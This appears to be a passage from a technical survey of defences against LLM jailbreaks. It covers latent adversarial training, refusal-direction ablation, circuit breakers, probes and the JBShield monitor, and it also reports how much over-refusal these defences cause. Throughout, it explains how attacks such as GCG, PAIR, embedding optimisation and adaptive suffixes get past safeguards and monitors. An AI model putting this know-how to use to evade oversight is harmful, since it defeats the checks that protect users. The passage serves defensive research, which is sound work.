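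The best evidence for wider coverage comes from backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt sets off. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from five models without using the triggers (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024). A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones higher scores. For one trigger, the score was −12.9 before training, −8.7 after ordinary preference training and 2.7 after the same training with perturbed activations. When Graham and colleagues searched for hidden passwords, they never found one longer than a single token, so a defence that relied on finding the trigger would probably have failed. The training did still need examples of the kind of harmful text that the backdoor produced.

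### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training perturbs the residual stream. Let $f_\theta$ be the lower part of the model, which turns request $x$ into activations, and $g_\theta$ the upper part, which turns activations into a reply. If $y$ is a refusal, the basic version solves

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big).$$

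The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$, of length at most $\epsilon$, that makes the refusal least likely. The outer problem is to adjust the weights to make the refusal likely despite that perturbation.

The size of $\epsilon$ matters. In the earlier toy example, the harmful mean (2, 1) and the harmless mean (0.8, −0.6) are 2 apart. With $\epsilon = 1$, the adversary can move the harmful mean halfway, to (1.4, 0.2), and the model can still learn to refuse there. With $\epsilon = 2$, it can reach the harmless mean, so a model with only these two numbers would have to refuse both requests or answer both. A real model has thousands of numbers per activation and may learn to use other differences between the requests.

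Sheshadri and colleagues used a targeted version, in which the adversary searches for the perturbation that makes a particular harmful answer most likely. They perturbed four evenly spaced layers, only at the prompt's tokens, and limited the perturbation separately at each layer. They also perturbed the input embeddings, and trained on harmless conversations to preserve the model's abilities. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B as percentages.

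| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR attack | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG attack | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |

Training with perturbations gave the lowest success rate for every attack, but it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about 2.5 points. A prompt disguised as a history question still bypassed the defence. The reported success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues checked some replies by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the replies the judge counted as harmful were not harmful. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of perturbing activations, because the training perturbed embeddings too.

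These tests used prompts and prefilled replies. When Yu and colleagues attacked the same team's released Llama-3 8B, GCG succeeded on 9.1% of requests, down from 27.1% on the original model. Ablating the refusal direction succeeded on 45.0%, down from 53.3%. Training on perturbed activations therefore protected the model much better against this text attack than against the edit. The 91% phrase score for steering in Mishra and colleagues' comparison is consistent with this. The training probably protected less against ablation because it limited the size of each perturbation and applied it at only four layers, whereas ablation acts at every layer.

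### Putting the refusal component back

Yu and colleagues trained models against ablation, on the theory that successful jailbreak prompts also work by removing the refusal component. They tested this with four kinds of attack (GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and handwritten templates) on Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. In each model, all four attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction.

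They then came close to testing whether jailbreaks share one bottleneck. While the model processed a successful jailbreak prompt, they reset the refusal component at each layer to its average on plain harmful requests and left the rest of the activation unchanged. Success rates, measured with the HarmBench classifier, fell sharply for all the attacks, and the researchers saw no loss in text quality.

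Yu and colleagues found that PAIR also suppresses the refusal direction, whereas Chua and colleagues had found that the direction stays active under PAIR in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B. The two teams may have measured different things. Yu and colleagues derived their direction by comparing harmful with harmless requests at the end of the user's turn, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly reflect whether a request is harmful. That direction may therefore contain much of the harmfulness signal, which PAIR suppresses.

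The experiment shows that restoring this component is enough to bring refusal back. It doesn't show that the prompts only lowered the component. Adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so it could also block a prompt that worked in another way.

### Training against ablation

Refusal-feature adversarial training removes the refusal direction from the activations on harmful requests and trains the model to refuse anyway. Its loss is

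$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H-R)\big] - (1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x', H')\big].$$

Here $H$ is the activations on harmful request $x$, $R$ is the refusal direction's contribution at every layer, and $y$ is a refusal. The method makes the edit with probability $q$. The last term trains the model to give a helpful answer $y'$ to a harmless request $x'$, with its activations $H'$ unedited. In the toy example, the edit moves (2, 1) onto the harmless mean, so the model has to use some other sign that the request is harmful.

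This method recomputes the refusal direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, rather than running an inner search. This adds about half a forward pass per step. Yu and colleagues justify the shortcut by arguing that ablating the direction approximates the worst perturbation an adversary could choose. Their evidence is that the refusal direction, when taken from the last few layers, did more damage than nearly all of 99 random vectors. That is a weak test, because a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions will rarely point in a direction useful to an attacker. An optimised perturbation would have been a fairer comparison.

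The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B in percent. The attack success rates are averages over three harm classifiers, and the last column comes from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look risky.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | MMLU | XSTest requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 97.2 |
| Refusal examples only | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 65.0 | 96.4 |
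| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 64.4 | 90.2 |
| Perturbed embeddings | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 65.0 | 96.6 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 63.8 | 98.0 |
| Refusal-feature training | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 65.2 | 97.6 |

Only refusal-feature training gave strong protection against ablation. The trained model answered 7.6% of requests harmfully with no attack, and ablation raised that by less than three percentage points. On Gemma 7B, the same training cut ablation's success rate from 92.8% to 18.8%. But the test used the same edit as the training. Wollschläger and colleagues found other directions that also switch off refusal, and a model that has learned to refuse without one direction may still depend on another.

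Some GCG suffixes still worked on the trained Llama-3 8B, and Yu and colleagues noticed that these often drew replies in Italian or heavy slang. The suffixes were evidently producing activations that the training hadn't covered. Yu and colleagues had computed the refusal direction from English requests in standard language, and they suggest using more varied requests.

### Circuit breakers

The methods above teach a model to refuse. Circuit breakers, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, instead aim to make a model unable to continue a harmful answer it has begun. Training permanently changes the model's activations on harmful text, using a frozen copy of the original model for comparison, and involves no perturbations or attacks.

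The training data contains harmful answers, mostly without the requests that led to them, and ordinary conversations. If $h_0$ is an activation in the frozen copy and $h$ the same activation in the model being trained, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = c_s \max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h)\big) + c_r \lVert h_0 - h \rVert.$$

The first term applies to the harmful answers and pushes $h$ to a right angle with its original value. In two dimensions, for example, training might move $h$ from (2, 1) to (−1, 2), which has a cosine similarity of 0 with the original, so this term would be zero. The second term applies to the ordinary conversations and keeps $h$ where it was. During training, the weight $c_s$ falls and $c_r$ rises until they are equal.

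On Llama-3 8B, the attack success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 44.5% to 2.5% for GCG, from 91.2% to 8.7% for an attack that steers the model's activations, and from 80.4% to 9.6% for an attack that optimises the input embeddings directly. Scores on ability tests fell by less than one percent.

The low success rate reported for the embedding attack probably meant that the optimiser had failed, because Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem suggests that an attacker who can choose any input vectors can reach almost any internal state. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) reran the attack with a different optimiser and starting text, and its success rate rose to 51.7%. It rose to 100% when they also sampled 20 replies per request and counted the attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The same attack also reached 100% on Llama-2 7B and Vicuna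 7B, ordinary models without circuit breakers, so circuit breakers gave no extra protection against it.

Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that their embedding attack is unrealistic for closed models, whose users can't supply embeddings. The attack alone didn't show whether the defence would hold against text. Nasr and colleagues later showed that it didn't, using their trained attacker, which got past the defence on every HarmBench request.

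### Layer-wise patch training

Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, used random perturbations, which need no optimiser. They drew a random vector, rescaled it to match the mean and standard deviation of the current activation's values, and added it at one layer before each new token. On Llama 3.1 8B, perturbing the most vulnerable layer produced unsafe replies to 41% of 100 harmful requests. For 96% of the requests, there was at least one layer where the perturbation produced an unsafe reply.

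Random directions had no effect on refusal in Reblitz-Richardson's test on OLMo-3, but he only projected them out, which removes a very small part of an activation. Adding a random vector with the same mean and standard deviation as the activation is a severe disturbance, because that vector is exactly as long as the activation. For example, (3, 1) and (1, 3) are the only pairs with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and they have the same length. Gu and colleagues nevertheless describe such shifts as minor. In their 96% result, the attack also got one try per layer, and the judge model agreed with human labels only 79% of the time.

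Layer-wise patch training adds the same kind of noise at the layers where each model proved fragile and trains it to give its original, safe reply. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on that reply. After 20 training steps, Gu and colleagues average the new weights with the old ones:

$$\theta = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{trained}} + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{original}}.$$

They choose the largest $\lambda$, up to 0.5, that keeps the model's score on CommonsenseQA, a reasoning test, within five points of the original. The table's attack columns give the average success rate of random perturbations, in percent, at the most fragile layer and its neighbours.

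| Chat model | $\lambda$ | Attack before | Attack after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5 | 57 | 22 | 76 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.5 | 29 | 9 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1 | 35 | 28 | 82 | 79 |

Llama 3.1 8B lost too much ability if it kept more than a tenth of the change, and it gained little robustness. Gu and colleagues tested the trained models on perturbed activations and on further sets of harmful requests, but not on optimised prompts. Their results therefore don't show whether training against noise helps against suffixes.

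### What the extra robustness costs

A defender who trains on perturbed activations wants the model to refuse in every state that a harmful prompt could produce. The perturbations will usually include many states that no prompt produces, and may miss some that harmful prompts do produce. Training on the unreachable states doesn't help against chat users, and it may make the model less capable or more likely to refuse harmless requests.

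Patch training gives the most direct evidence that these defences can reduce a model's abilities, because the limit on lost ability determined how much of the defence each model could keep. The other defences cause small losses on standard tests, but those tests can miss over-refusal. Zou and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that circuit breakers raised the rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 8B and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral 7B. For a service with many ordinary users, nearly tripling the refusal rate could matter more than losing half a point on a reasoning test. On Llama-3 8B, refusal-feature training caused no such rise on XSTest, but its training data included 150 other XSTest requests, which makes that test easier.

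It is less clear that training on states no prompt can reach causes the over-refusal. R2D2 trains only on real suffixes, so prompts can reach every state it trains on, yet it caused the most over-refusal in the comparison by Yu and colleagues. On Mistral 7B, it cut the share of XSTest requests answered from 92.4% to 80.0%. Refusal-feature training cut it to 88.4%, as did training on refusal examples alone, with no perturbation. Much of the over-refusal therefore seems to come from teaching a model to refuse more, regardless of what the training attacks.

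For a closed model, the bigger problem seems to be activation states that the training misses. Examples include the Italian and slang replies and the history question that got past latent adversarial training. Perturbing activations only at the prompt's tokens also misses changes that arise later, as the model processes its own reply. A larger $\epsilon$ would cover more of these states, but it would also bring more harmful requests within reach of harmless ones.

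### Reading activations with a probe

A monitor avoids this bargain by leaving the weights alone. The simplest is a linear probe, which computes

$$s = w\cdot a + b$$

from an activation $a$ and flags the request when $s$ exceeds a threshold. Training on labelled examples sets $w$ and $b$. The calculation takes about 4,000 multiplications for an activation in Llama-3 8B, while the model itself needs roughly 8 billion for each token, so the added computing is negligible.

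A direction that controls behaviour, such as the refusal direction, may be a poor choice of $w$ for a detector. In the toy example, the suffix that moved the harmful request to (1.6, −1.2) lowered its refusal component to 0, the same as for a harmless request, so a probe along the refusal direction would classify the jailbreak as harmless. A probe along (0.8, −0.6) detects the suffix because it gives 2 for the jailbreak and 1 for ordinary requests, though it can't distinguish ordinary harmful requests from harmless ones.

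Zou and colleagues tested probes that check every token of the reply and stop the model as soon as one looks harmful. They set the threshold so that the probes interrupted about as many WildChat conversations as circuit breakers did. On Llama-3 8B, a linear probe reduced the average attack success rate across five tests, including one with no attack, from 32.6% to 9.0%. A small neural network reduced it to 6.8%, and circuit breakers reduced it to 3.1%. The probe figures are optimistic because the attackers didn't know about the probes.

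Chua and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal signals can return while the model writes. Checking the reply as well as the prompt may therefore catch harmful requests that looked harmless when the model read them.

False alarms limit any monitor. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and 1,000 of them are jailbreaks. A monitor that catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of other requests would raise 900 correct alarms and about 50,000 false ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be false. A service could use the flags to trigger a second, more careful check, but blocking every flagged request would also block many that are not jailbreaks.

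### Breaking and rebuilding JBShield

JBShield is a monitor that scores each prompt for harmful content and for signs of a jailbreak, computing each score from a single layer. It flags a prompt only if both scores are high. Its developers reported that no GCG-based attack got past it on Llama-3 8B. Derya and Sunar (2026) showed in *Revisiting JBShield* that an attacker who knows how a monitor works can optimise text against it. Up to 53.4% of the suffixes they generated in their main tests both evaded JBShield and produced harmful replies.

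Suffixes optimised only to suppress the refusal direction did not evade the monitor. Its harmful-content score flagged at least 92% of them, and its jailbreak score flagged all of them. This supports the distinction Zhao and colleagues drew between refusing and recognising harm, and suggests that a monitor should read more than the refusal direction.

Their replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification, measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the refusal direction at three layers and the last five tokens. The 15 numbers form a fingerprint $f$. The monitor compares it with the fingerprints of ordinary prompts using the Mahalanobis distance,

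$$d = \sqrt{(f-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is their mean and $\Sigma$ their covariance. This distance counts a deviation as large if ordinary prompts rarely vary that much. If one number has a standard deviation of 0.1 and another 0.5, and they vary independently, a deviation of 0.3 contributes a distance of 3 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

The monitor measures a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful ones, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. It leaves plain harmful requests to the model's own refusal training. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, whereas JBShield needs 30 from each family of attack.

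At a 5% false-positive rate, the new monitor caught all 164 suffixes optimised against JBShield. At a 1% rate, it caught 81% of them. It did worse than JBShield on some standard attacks, catching 88% of GCG prompts to JBShield's 98%, and 58% of PAIR prompts to JBShield's 77%. Derya and Sunar found that PAIR's fluent requests produce activations close to those of harmless prompts.

They then attacked the new monitor with full knowledge of how it works. The best attack succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims, arguing that a suffix that suppresses refusal can't also look harmless. Arditi and colleagues' measurements on Qwen 1.8B cast doubt on this explanation, because a successful suffix reduced the refusal component to about the level of harmless requests, which would make the prompt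 look more harmless.

The attack may also have been weaker than intended. Its printed formula rewards fingerprints that are far from the harmless ones, which is the opposite of its stated purpose. If the code matches the formula, the 7% result is weak evidence of how a competent attacker would do. All the tests used one model, Llama-3 8B.

### Whether the gap protects a monitor

A monitor on a closed model only has to work on states that prompts produce, not every state that someone editing activations could create. Derya and Sunar cite work by Bailey and colleagues, who evaded monitors that used thousands of numbers from raw activations. That attack optimised embeddings, so it may not work with text.

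The gap gives much less protection to a monitor that reads only a few numbers. By the rough count used earlier, a 20-token suffix carries about 360 bits, while bringing each of the 15 numbers in the fingerprint into the correct sixteenth of its range would take about 60. That leaves plenty of suitable suffixes, so the monitor has to read a signal that a prompt can't change without also losing the harmful answer. PAIR's results suggest that the refusal component at the end of the prompt is not such a signal.

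### Open weights

These defences don't help once anyone can download the model. A monitor is separate software, so a person who runs the model can leave it out. Training stays in the weights, but the user can reach states that no prompt can produce by editing the activations, optimising the embeddings or training the model further. The results for refusal-feature training show that a developer can block a known edit, but not that the model would resist an edit chosen in response to that training. Che and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could jailbreak every safety-tuned version of Llama-3 8B they tested.

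Someone with the model's weights can also combine attacks. When Gu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, a short GCG search alone succeeded on 14% of requests. Adding random perturbations raised this to 93%, counting a request as a success if the attack worked at any layer.

Latent adversarial training can make tampering somewhat harder. Sheshadri and colleagues used it to strengthen methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge, then tried to restore the knowledge by training on two examples up to 20 times. This recovered, on average, 74.7% of the lost performance in models without latent adversarial training and 59.9% in models with it.
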